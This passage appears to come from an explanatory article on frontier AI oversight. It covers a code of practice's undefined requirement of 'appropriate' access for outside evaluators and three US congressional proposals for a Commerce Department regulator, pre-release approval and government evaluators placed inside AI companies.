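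Under the code, signatories should also use independent outside evaluators, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can do without them if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both cite the code while disagreeing about whether a week of access to a model with its safeguards on was appropriate.

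The United States has no equivalent federal law. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how directly they would affect a developer's tests. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the closest of the proposals to drug regulation, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator would then have to decide what evidence to accept. If it relied on the scores in a developer's system card, any mistakes in the test would carry over into its decision.

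The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Depending on their powers, they might be able to question a test's harness or budget before the developer had a final score to defend. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which means mid-2028 at the earliest.
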